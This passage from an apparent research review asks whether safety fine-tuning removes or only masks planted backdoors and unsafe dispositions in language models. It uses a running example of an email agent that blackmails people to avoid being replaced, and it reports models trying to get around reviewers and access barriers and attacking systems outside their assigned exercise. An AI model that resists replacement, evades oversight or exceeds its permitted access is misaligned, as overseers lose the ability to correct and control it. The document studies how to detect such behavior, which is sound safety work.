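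The baseline causes the opposite problem for GPT-OSS-20B. The model followed the grading code 91.5% of the time before planting, so planting could add only seven percentage points. When SFT reduced the rate to 9.5%, it mostly taught the model to resist a cue it already followed before planting. That is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether SFT removes a planted objective.

The tests of later training contain a larger conflict. The two smaller models began those tests with an average shortcut rate of 47.3% after SFT cleanup, but the main results imply about 20%. The questions may explain some of the gap, since the 47.3% figure includes a second set of science questions that the cleanup never used. If so, the correction was weaker on unfamiliar questions, as masking would predict. But the researchers say their main evaluation also used unseen questions, and a summary for one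 Qwen3-4B run implies a rate of about 73% on questions from the original source. These figures can't be reconciled as they stand.

The objectives were also simple, each pairing a short, recognizable cue with a one-letter answer, and the researchers knew both when they ran the cleanup. They acknowledge that SFT may have worked best partly because it overwrites what a model previously learned on the same kind of input. The experiments do support the claim that SFT can largely suppress a planted habit when the demonstrations include its trigger, an advantage that the email agent's developers lack.

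After a cleanup with SFT, later training did little to bring the shortcuts back in the two smaller models. Further SFT on ordinary questions lowered the average rate of shortcut use from 47.3% to 32.7%, while clean models given the same training ended at 28% to 30%. Further SFT was nearly as effective after a failed cleanup with DPO, lowering the rate from 88.7% to 36.1%. Further DPO raised the average rate slightly in these models. In GPT-OSS-20B, further DPO reversed the one cleanup in which DPO had clearly worked, raising use of the metadata shortcut from 31.0% to 90.5%.

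### The same test with unrelated training afterwards

He et al. ran a clearer version of this experiment. They planted a similar habit of following cues to a wrong answer, then measured how often each model switched to the wrong answer when cued on a question it could answer correctly. GPT-OSS-20B switched 26.1% of the time before planting and 70.3% after. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 19.8% and 71.9%.

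The cleanup used 1,000 new questions with the cues present. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tuned every model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the cues. They also tested PEARL, their own version of GRPO. It forces the model to begin with part of a recorded bad answer and rewards it for recovering, so the model practices in states it would no longer reach on its own.

| Cleanup method | GPT-OSS-20B, after cleanup | After reasoning training | Qwen3-4B, after cleanup | After reasoning training |
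|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

SFT again took both models far below their original rates. Unrelated reasoning training then nearly doubled GPT-OSS-20B's rate, so part of the effect was temporary. The planted habit may have been returning, or the model may have been losing a newly taught resistance to cues and drifting back toward its original 26.1%. To tell these apart, researchers would need to put a clean copy through the same cleanup and reasoning training.

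GRPO worked on the larger model, unlike in the technical report. On the smaller model it collapsed, and accuracy on questions without cues fell by about half. One pass of SFT beforehand prevented the collapse in shortcut training and brought the rate down to 1.3%, presumably because the model then gave some honest answers for GRPO to reinforce. He and colleagues also tried SFT with recovery examples, in which the model starts an answer badly and then corrects it, an approach adapted from Qi and colleagues. This left slightly higher rates than plain SFT on both models.

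They also corrected a copy of GPT-OSS-20B that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Since no single cue set off the behavior, they used general safety examples. SFT reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to under 4%, and the reasoning training then reduced them to 0.9%. These tests used the standard open-ended questions without a coding prompt, so they could have missed the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

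### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Developers rarely deploy an agent straight after a safety correction. They keep training it to be more useful, and that training can undo the correction even if no example is harmful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that an agent could handle carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the record, whereas afterwards it asked the user to confirm the amount.

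Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived with

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

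For example, suppose a model's safety score is 1.3 out of 3 after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.31 after both in sequence. Persistence is then (2.31 − 1.3) / (2.5 − 1.3), or 84%. The average in Plaut's experiments was also 84% at both training strengths tested, and the averages for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%.

Plaut had expected helpfulness training to destroy most of the safety gain. It may not have done so because the helpfulness training was weak in general. Plaut is skeptical of this explanation but hasn't ruled it out, and it fits the finding that when the order was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training. The safer models were also less helpful, and no sequence of training produced a model that was clearly better at both. An agent that always asks before acting would score well on safety, but its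 developers might soon want to train that habit away.

DPO also succeeded here, although it nearly always failed in the technical report. It probably had more to learn from here, because nobody had trained these models to be careless almost every time, and the pairs of responses came from the runs of 27 different models.

### Ordinary agent demonstrations

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on harmless demonstrations had a much worse effect on safety. They fine-tuned chat models on successful runs of web browsing or coding, then gave the models harmful tasks in the same field.

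| Model and field | Harmful tasks completed, before | After | Harmful tasks refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% | 54.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% | 66.1% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% | 72.4% | 13.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
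| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but not always because it had become less likely to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful web tasks than before, yet completed four times as many because it had become better at using websites. Similarly, the robots in HazardArena completed more hazardous tasks as their skills improved. Llama's refusal rate on the web tasks fell from 31.8% to 7.9%, which is better evidence that training on harmless runs weakened a safe disposition.

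Before fine-tuning, Llama's refusals nearly always began with the same few words. Fine-tuning replaced these with words that start a task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned web agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful task, but it also completed fewer than half as many legitimate tasks, which makes the method impractical. Still, the result suggests that ordinary demonstrations had masked the web agent's ability to refuse, much as safety demonstrations can mask an unsafe disposition. On coding tasks, the same opening raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1%.

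Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast with Plaut's result. Hahm and colleagues used SFT and measured obedience to harmful requests, while Plaut used DPO and mainly measured carelessness with legitimate ones. Hahm's models also had only their original developers' safety training, while Plaut's had just been trained to behave safely on tasks much like the test. This last difference fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that safety training in chats did not carry over well to agentic work. If this difference is the main cause, a correction should last longer when its demonstrations resemble the agent's real tasks, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

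### Harmless requests that a model tends to refuse

Some harmless training examples are riskier than others. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train three small models on harmless requests that the models often refused, perhaps because the wording sounded dangerous. Each request came with an ordinary, harmless answer, and a safety filter flagged none of the examples.

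The researchers then tested the models on harmful requests and scored the answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help. On one standard test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after training on the requests it tended to refuse, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The other models' scores followed the same order. In each case, the model had learned to answer requests it used to refuse, and this carried over to requests it should have kept refusing.

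Wang and colleagues varied the wording of 100 training requests while keeping the answers the same. The more often the original model refused a version of the requests, the more harmful its answers became after training on that version. The harmfulness score was 1.07 for a version it initially refused 6% of the time and 2.03 for one it refused 88% of the time.

How far the model's compliance spread beyond the training requests also depended on whether it could learn a narrower rule. Before training, it refused requests from two of the datasets at almost the same rate, 91% and 94%. It answered 69% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset, but only 5% after training on the second, because the requests in the second shared a surface feature and the model could learn to make an exception only for requests with that feature. These results come from single runs, but the gap is large.

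A cue can therefore limit where a model applies a lesson, whether the lesson is harmful or safe. By the same reasoning, developers who want a safe lesson to spread should vary everything in their demonstrations except the behavior, though Wang and colleagues tested only harmful lessons. The email agent's developers face a more immediate risk. If their correction makes the agent refuse too much, they may train it to answer harmless emails that sound threatening, which could weaken its refusal to write real threats.

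### No fixed ranking of methods

The technical report ranked SFT far ahead of DPO, but DPO did better in some of the experiments in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used six methods to make safety-trained chat models unsafe, then tried to make them safe again with the same six. Four were forms of SFT that train only a small number of parameters (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3). The other two were DPO and ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference between two responses. The table shows how correcting Llama 3.1 with SFT or DPO changed its share of unsafe answers to 1,900 dangerous questions.

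| How the model became unsafe | Correction by SFT with LoRA | Correction by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −31 points | 0 |
| QLoRA | −26 points | +2 points |
| AdaLoRA | −35 points | −76 points |
| IA3 | −9 points | −52 points |
| DPO | +5 points | −37 points |
| ORPO | −34 points | −76 points |

DPO either worked far better than SFT or did nothing, depending on how the model had become unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT tends to copy the surface of the safe answers, while DPO learns the difference between safer and less safe ones and so generalizes better. This explanation fits data covering many kinds of danger better than it fits a one-letter answer with a known cue. It also doesn't explain why DPO did nothing after LoRA and QLoRA. Perhaps those methods had made the unsafe answers so certain that DPO's loss stopped changing the model, as in the technical report, but the experiments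 did not test this. DPO also lowered the model's general ability by 4 to 12 points on a 100-point scale.

They then used ORPO to alternate harmful and corrective training on Llama 3.1 for five rounds. After each correction, the model was somewhat less safe than after the previous one. The harmful training also became less effective, and the model's general ability declined modestly.

Google's Gemma 2 gave a different result. Only ORPO had made it unsafe, so most of the corrective training was applied to models that were still largely safe. Several corrections increased unsafe answers, by 9 to 25 points with LoRA and by 19 to 40 points with ORPO.

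## Whether the old behavior is still stored in the model

In the pirate experiment, a backdoor that no test could trigger came back after further training, so some of it must have survived in the parameters. Researchers have tried to find such remains directly. They can measure how far fine-tuning moved the parameters and the activations (also called hidden states), the lists of numbers that each layer of the network uses to represent each token. They can also look for traces of the old behavior in the activations, alter a few internal parts to see whether the behavior returns, or retrain the model briefly on the old behavior to see how fast it comes back.

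### The wrapper account

The view that fine-tuning adds only a "wrapper" comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models on artificial tasks, so they knew what each model had learned. One model was trained to count a given letter in a string, and that letter was nearly always a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings with exactly one more b than a, so it could solve the task by counting the a's and adding one. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model, it became good at counting a's again and worse at counting b's.

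This result depended on the fine-tuning setup. It was clearest when the learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, the models lost some of the old ability in certain conditions. The training data also offered an easy shortcut, and the email agent's transcripts may offer one too.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied safety training, mostly in small artificial models, and checked their results on Meta's Llama models. They subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it to get the change, ΔW. ΔW strongly affected the activations for unsafe requests but barely affected those for safe ones, so the two formed separate clusters. Successful jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, produced activations close to those for safe requests. ΔW then had little effect, and the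 model answered as if the request were harmless.

They also varied the strength of the change:

W(α) = W_before + α × ΔW

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the safety-trained one. Values above 1 made models trained with SFT more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving their performance on safe requests. These results fit the idea that safety training makes a small addition to the model that acts only on inputs the model classifies as unsafe.

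### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Later studies also found that fine-tuning leaves much of a model in place, but that it changes more than the word "wrapper" suggests. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on four tasks, including refusing harmful requests. After the safety training, activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.980 with those of the original model. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The similarity measured on those features was only 0.707 after the safety training and 0.557 after training on a language reasoning task. Fine-tuning also disturbed features unrelated to the task.

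The dictionary was built for the original model, so part of the drop may occur only because it fits the fine-tuned model's activations poorly. Still, near-identical activations are weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

Further training can also change which parts of a model carry out a task. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tracked these parts during further training of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The attention components involved, which carry information between tokens, were often replaced by others. The components between them, which earlier research associates with stored knowledge, mostly stayed the same. A researcher who identified the components behind the email agent's threats before the correction and checked only those afterwards might therefore find nothing, even if the behavior had just moved to other components.

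A large change in a model's weights doesn't show that a behavior is gone. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for making models forget specified text. Two of the methods moved the weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model almost equally far, by 0.75 and 0.77 on the same scale. After identical retraining, a score for reproducing the forgotten text rose by 0.21 for the first model and 0.64 for the second.

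Their explanation is that how much of the text returns depends on which weights changed. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation entering it, so training can't change a weight whose input is zero on the training data. If forgetting depends on weights whose inputs are nonzero only on the forgotten text, later training on other text won't change them. Across 30 models, a measure based on this idea had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much the text returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. By the same reasoning, training the email agent on ordinary invoices might not change weights that respond mainly to replacement notices, whether those weights store the correction or the old tendency.

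### Reading the old behavior from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For an activation h, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + c),

where the researchers fit w and c to labeled examples. Suppose a probe uses the corrected email agent's activations to predict whether the original agent would have made a threat in the same situation, and it is right 95% of the time. The information is clearly there. But the probe may only be detecting the replacement notice, which the corrected agent also has to notice, and its accuracy doesn't show that the agent uses the information to choose an action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly warns against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network.

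A comparison model makes a probe more informative. Jain and colleagues (2023) also trained small models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. They probed these models for twists and compared them with two others, one pretrained on stories with twists and one on stories without them. At the lower learning rate, fine-tuning removed no meaningful amount of the information about twists.

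Unlearning research has found the same gap between models' outputs and their internals. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained without the unwanted data. Many of the unlearned models matched the retrained ones in their outputs but differed from them internally by more than retrained models differ from each other. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) tested existing methods for making image classifiers forget 100 of 1,000 categories and found that they mainly changed the last layer.

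### Altering a few parts

Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes because they show what changes the model's behavior. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by amplifying internal features linked to the forgotten category. With most methods, the classifiers often recognized the category again without retraining.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied something closer to a disposition, a language model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They looked at attention heads, which select the earlier tokens to draw information from. In three models, they reset eight heads to the outputs those heads gave without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

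These heads already existed in the pretrained models. When Gupta and colleagues copied the heads' pretrained weights into the finished assistant, it gave in to hints roughly as often as before. A pretrained Llama model fine-tuned on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, gave in during chats at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Even with no fine-tuning, placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue in the prompt raised the rate of giving in from 22% to 69% on a set of questions where an assistant model gave in.

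Part of that increase probably comes from the pretrained model learning to answer in chat format at all, since it rarely answered correctly in that format before. The heads also play only a modest role outside multiple-choice questions. But the result still changes the wrapper account, because training can switch a tendency on or off by changing when a model uses parts it already has. Even a model that never showed the tendency may have those parts, so finding them in a corrected model is not evidence that the correction failed.

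An intervention can also create a behavior instead of revealing a stored one. When Gupta and colleagues added one fixed direction to the pretrained model's activations, it followed 87% of the hints, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. A strong enough intervention might similarly make many models write a threat. Before treating a restored behavior as evidence that the model had stored it, researchers should apply the same intervention to a model that never had the behavior.

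Removing a direction from a model's activations also has limits. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small model that takes images and text to give racist answers about photographs of people. Its misalignment score on unrelated images rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on a 100-point scale. Subtracting the average difference between its activations and the original model's reduced the score to 50.4 at best, so the misalignment was not confined to that direction. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 safe examples from another field reduced it to 40.8, still far above the original 1.4.

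### Inside inoculated models

Two studies from 2026 examine the internals of models trained with inoculation prompting, in which a behavior disappears in ordinary use but returns with certain prompts. They don't show what happens inside a model that developers correct with good examples after it has learned the behavior.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports experiments with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on harmful advice with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tested them with many other prompts. For each test prompt, they compared the model's hidden state just before it answered with the average hidden state from training. They also used an embedding model to compare the wording of the prompts. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and how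 strongly the prompts brought the behavior back. It also includes results for a second behavior, answering in capital letters.

| Behavior and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

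The researchers point out that these are only correlations. Another difficulty is that the rate of the behavior they predicted for each prompt includes whatever the prompt would cause in an untrained model. Restoring the malicious prompt raised misaligned answers in the smaller model from 1.2% to 48.1%, but telling a model to be evil will have some effect even without any training.

An experiment that one researcher posted on a forum in August 2026 suggests this effect can be large. The researcher trained copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. With the malicious prompt restored, an inoculated copy gave misaligned answers to general questions 36.8% of the time. The original model did so 39.7% of the time under the same prompt, so the inoculated copy's increase when the prompt was restored is not evidence of hidden misalignment.

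The inoculated copy, however, had clearly retained the bad medical advice. The researcher scored how closely answers to new medical questions resembled that advice, from 0 to 1. The inoculated copy scored 0.048 without its training prompt and 0.787 with it, slightly above the 0.765 of a copy trained on the same advice without inoculation.

Another copy was trained with irrelevant facts as prompts, such as a sentence saying that Iceland has no mosquitoes. Restoring these prompts raised misalignment on general questions to 22.6%, compared with 0.2% for the untrained model. Four new sentences of similar form on other subjects had about the same effect. This is much better evidence of stored misalignment, because the prompts had almost no effect on the untrained model.

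Internal measurements can also mislead. In the same experiment, the researcher found a direction in the activations that separated the misaligned copy from the original model. Removing it cut misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size cut them only to 21.1%. Yet a copy trained on correct medical advice, which behaved as well as the original, lay 61% of the way from the original to the misaligned copy along this direction. Much of what the direction measured was therefore medical training in general. This is one researcher's work on a single model and dataset, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but any study of this kind needs a control like the copy trained on correct advice.

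### Examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can also override fine-tuning without changing any parameters. *Representational de-collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, studies this with a simple artificial task. SFT made the model's internal representations of inputs with the same label more alike. As the prompt supplied more examples that contradicted the fine-tuning, the model began to follow them, and its representations became rich again, much as they had been before SFT. The examples overrode fine-tuning more easily in larger models.

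This suggests that the model could still form its earlier representations after SFT. It doesn't prove that an old disposition had returned, because a model can also learn something new from a prompt. To tell which happened, researchers could give the same examples to a model that never had the disposition. The email agent could come across such examples by accident, for instance if its inbox contained a long exchange in which threats repeatedly worked.

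### Timing the return

A relearning test retrains the corrected model briefly on the old behavior. If much of the behavior is still stored, it should return faster than a new behavior could be learned. The test therefore needs a comparable model that never had the behavior and goes through the same retraining. Let r_new(k) and r_ref(k) be the unsafe rates of the two models after k training steps. The result to look at is

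excess return = [r_new(k) − r_new(0)] − [r_ref(k) − r_ref(0)].

Suppose the corrected email agent and the comparison model both start with a 1% blackmail rate. If training on 50 examples of blackmail raises the first to 30% and the second to 4%, the excess return is 26 percentage points. If both reach 30%, the test shows only that blackmail is easy to teach.

In their story experiment, Jain and colleagues also retrained a comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Before retraining, it put twists in 12% of its stories, as did two of the fine-tuned models. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models were at 56% and 44%, and the comparison model was at 31%. By 3,000 steps, all three were between 75% and 81%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence, because the fine-tuned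 models quickly reached a level that the comparison models never did.

More recent unlearning research shows a much larger gap. Chen and colleagues retrained Llama models on a mixture of text they were supposed to forget and text they were supposed to keep. The table shows results for the one-billion-parameter model. Higher scores mean it reproduced more of the text it was supposed to forget.

| Model | Forgotten text, before retraining | After retraining | General ability, before retraining |
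|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the text | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| Unlearned by NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| Unlearned by RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Unlearned by pruning selected weights | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the text less likely, NPO does so through a preference loss, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the text. The comparison model hardly improved, so the retraining was too brief to teach the text from scratch. The large increases in the next three models must therefore come mostly from what they had retained of the text. Pruning came closest to the comparison model, but the pruned model also lost about a third of its general ability.

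A model damaged by unlearning can appear to resist relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. Two versions whose general behavior had stayed largely intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Others regained little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general behavior.

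A corrected model can also relearn the behavior more slowly than the comparison model. *UNO* (2025) reports this for models that generate handwritten digits, though results differed sharply on other datasets. Slower relearning may mean that the correction both deleted the behavior and pushed the model away from it.

Faster relearning may only reflect a difference in how often the models made threats before retraining. Suppose the corrected agent makes threats in 1% of runs and the comparison model in 0.01%. A developer who tests each 50 times will probably see no threats from either. If retraining then adds 5 to the log-odds of a threat in both models, the threat rate rises to 60% in the corrected agent and about 1.5% in the comparison model. This gap comes entirely from the difference in starting rates, which the first test was too small to detect. Researchers should therefore measure the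 starting rates more precisely, for example from the probabilities the models assign to a threat.

### Knowledge and inclination

Most relearning tests measure knowledge, such as facts about authors or dangerous biology. If a model relearns the facts quickly, they were still stored in it. The email agent could always write a threat, so a relearning test for it has to measure whether it becomes inclined to make one. After retraining, researchers could test both models in the blackmail scenario without asking for threats, and separately instruct them to write one. If both can write a threat on request but only the corrected agent does so unasked, the disposition has returned. The experiments with planted shortcuts described earlier came closer to this test, since researchers compared the corrected models with clean ones after further training.

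How strongly recovery indicates storage also depends on the retraining data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used one unlearning method to lower a model's accuracy on forgotten text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. Fine-tuning once on that text raised accuracy to about 77%. Some of the recovery could be new learning, since the retraining supplied the missing text. In other experiments, fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored forgotten material, though more slowly. This is clearer evidence of storage, because unrelated text can't teach the missing facts. For the email agent, the equivalent would be threats that return after training on scheduling and invoices.

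Xu and colleagues also found that when unlearning had caused a general collapse in performance, relearning often restored it, but jailbreaks and worked examples in the prompt did not. A behavior may therefore still be stored in the parameters even when prompting fails to bring it back.

### What a safe agent has to keep

The unlearning results give some support to the view that any stored trace of unsafe behavior is a weakness, since models that kept more than the comparison model often recovered quickly. *Erased, but Not Gone* also links what remained inside its models to the recovery of information in relearning attacks.

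But the email agent has to represent threats to recognize them in its inbox or its own drafts. Jain and colleagues (2024) found that stronger safety training pushed the activations of safe and unsafe requests further apart, so unsafe requests would be easier to detect with a probe in the safer models. Deleting these representations might make the agent more dangerous, because it could no longer tell a threat from a firm reminder.

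These arguments are about different things a model might store. The agent needs its representation of threats, but it doesn't need a link that makes it write a threat when somebody plans to replace it. Researchers can't determine whether that link remains by using a probe that detects the representation. They could instead strengthen the agent's internal features for coercion while it drafts a reply to a notice that it will be replaced. If the agent reconsiders the draft, the features are helping it recognize a threat. If it starts to make a threat and a comparison model under the same intervention does not, the old link has probably survived.

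The second argument is stronger when the only evidence is that information remains, since a safe model would also contain much of it. The first is stronger when the behavior returns unusually fast. Both depend on a good comparison model, which the email agent's developers may not have. They could use another company's model that doesn't make threats, but its training would differ in so many other ways that, if threats returned faster in their own model, they could not confidently attribute this to what the correction left behind.

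## Tests that can tell removal from masking

Developers who can't see what a correction left inside their model can still test the model in states where removal and masking would lead to different behavior. The email agent's developers can compare the agent from before the correction, the corrected agent, and a model that doesn't make threats. Since no available comparison model is ideal, they should also run a version of each scenario in which nobody plans to replace the agent.

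### Why held-out demonstrations can't settle it

Developers often set aside a tenth of their demonstrations before training and check afterwards whether the model reproduces them. This detects a model that has memorized individual transcripts. But a random split puts the same kinds of state in both sets, so the held-out transcripts also show emailed notices and polite histories. In the invented figures for the email agent, the masked and the fully corrected versions both make threats in 1% of such cases. A larger held-out set would measure that rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show what either version does when the notice arrives in a calendar entry.

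An evaluation similarly loses its value once developers train on it. Suppose a masked agent would pass an unfamiliar test 20% of the time and a truly corrected agent 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the disposition was removed by 4.75. After training on close copies of the test, both agents might pass 95% of the time, and a pass would leave the odds unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues see this danger in honeypot training, which improved honeypot scores but not broader audit measures. They warn that it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Developers can also make a test less informative without training on it, for example by trying ten versions of a correction and keeping the one that scores best.

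### Long runs

The most direct test is to run the corrected agent through complete episodes in a sandbox, where simulated colleagues respond to whatever it writes and nobody resets it after a mistake. The comparison model does the same tasks. If the correction removed the disposition, the two models should act unsafely about equally often at every stage, including after they have sent a hostile message. If the correction only masked it, the corrected agent should act unsafely more often as runs get longer, mostly after it has reached situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

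Li and colleagues used a small version of this design, with one run on each of 100 tasks, and found that continued SFT made their student model worse at imitation.

Long runs can mislead when the agent rarely reaches a dangerous state. If it starts a quarrel in 1% of runs, 200 runs will contain about two quarrels, and the absence of threats in those two is very little evidence that the agent won't make them. Developers should report how many runs reached a dangerous state as well as how many ended badly.

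### Continuing the old agent's runs

Developers can get more quarrels from recorded runs of the uncorrected agent. They cut some runs just before a threat and others just after one, then have the corrected agent, the uncorrected agent and the comparison model continue from the same points. All three also continue from uneventful histories of the same length, which shows how much of any difference comes from the quarrel. The corrected agent should behave like the comparison model if the correction removed the disposition, and like the uncorrected agent if the correction only masked it.

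The histories should come from real runs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed coding agents an example of cheating on a task. The agents copied it in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. A quarrel the developers invent might similarly fail to bring out behavior that a real one would.

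OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large test of this kind, based on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had earlier given to various models. The researchers kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, then had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new final turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these conversations represent ordinary use well, they probably contain few situations as bad as the email agent's quarrels.

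The old agent may also have written a history that the corrected agent would never produce. If the corrected agent makes a threat when continuing such a history, the correction did not remove the disposition on every possible input, but it may still have removed it in the states the agent will reach. The long runs help show how often the corrected agent produces such histories by itself.

### Matched prompts

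To look for cues, developers can give the agent each task twice, changing only one feature that the old bad training data may have had. The quantity to measure is

extra cue effect = [r_new(cue) − r_new(no cue)] − [r_ref(cue) − r_ref(no cue)].

One test measures how much more a cue increases unsafe behavior in the corrected model than in a comparison model. The difference should be close to zero if the correction removed the disposition, and positive if the cue still triggers the old behavior. The comparison model is necessary because some cues make any model behave worse.

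Dubiński and colleagues ran such a control. They fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 on conversations in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but an average of 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials. Seven copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note, so neither the wording of the note nor fine-tuning on code in general explains the difference. The effect depends on the model, since the same training and note produced only 0.3% misaligned answers in GPT-4o.

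A matched test finds nothing if the developers choose the wrong feature. The email agent's developers don't know which training data led to the threats, but they can compare old runs that contained a threat with similar runs that didn't. They might then vary the message format, the sender's rank or the tool names. A null result would apply only to the features they tried.

### Scenarios the curators never saw

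Someone outside the curation team should write new families of scenarios, not just new wordings, and keep them secret until training is over. In one family, the agent might manage payroll and learn that an employee plans to report it. In another, it might negotiate with a supplier whose secrets it has read. The developers should also run the agent from before fine-tuning on these scenarios, because if it was already safe there, a safe result afterward isn't evidence that training changed anything. If fine-tuning removed the unsafe disposition, unsafe behavior should fall about as far in the new families as in those the demonstrations covered, rather than mainly in the latter, as it would if the agent had learned only a narrow rule.

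OpenAI built two tests after GPT-6 Astra had finished training. One starts just after an automatic reviewer has rejected the agent's command, and the other just after the working environment has denied it access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of runs and the access barrier in 64%. For Astra, the rates were zero and 19%. The first test alone would have missed Astra's attempts to get around the access barrier, although the two situations are very similar.

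Results can differ even more when another organization writes the scenarios. In a third test, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a vulnerable server outside the assigned target. Astra never attacked the server, whereas Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

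Secret scenarios can mislead if they are less independent of the training data than they seem. Anthropic's blackmail scenario is public, so the curators and the outside writers may both have drawn on it, and a newer model may have read about it in pretraining.

### Blind tests on planted flaws

Developers also need to know whether their tests can detect masking. To find out, one team can make ten copies of a model and plant a flaw in five of them that appears only in response to a trigger. It then trains those five on safe demonstrations that leave out the trigger, which should mask the flaw. The other five get the same amount of training, with harmless examples in place of the ones that plant the flaw. A second team, which doesn't know which copies are flawed, runs the tests and tries to identify those five. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right.

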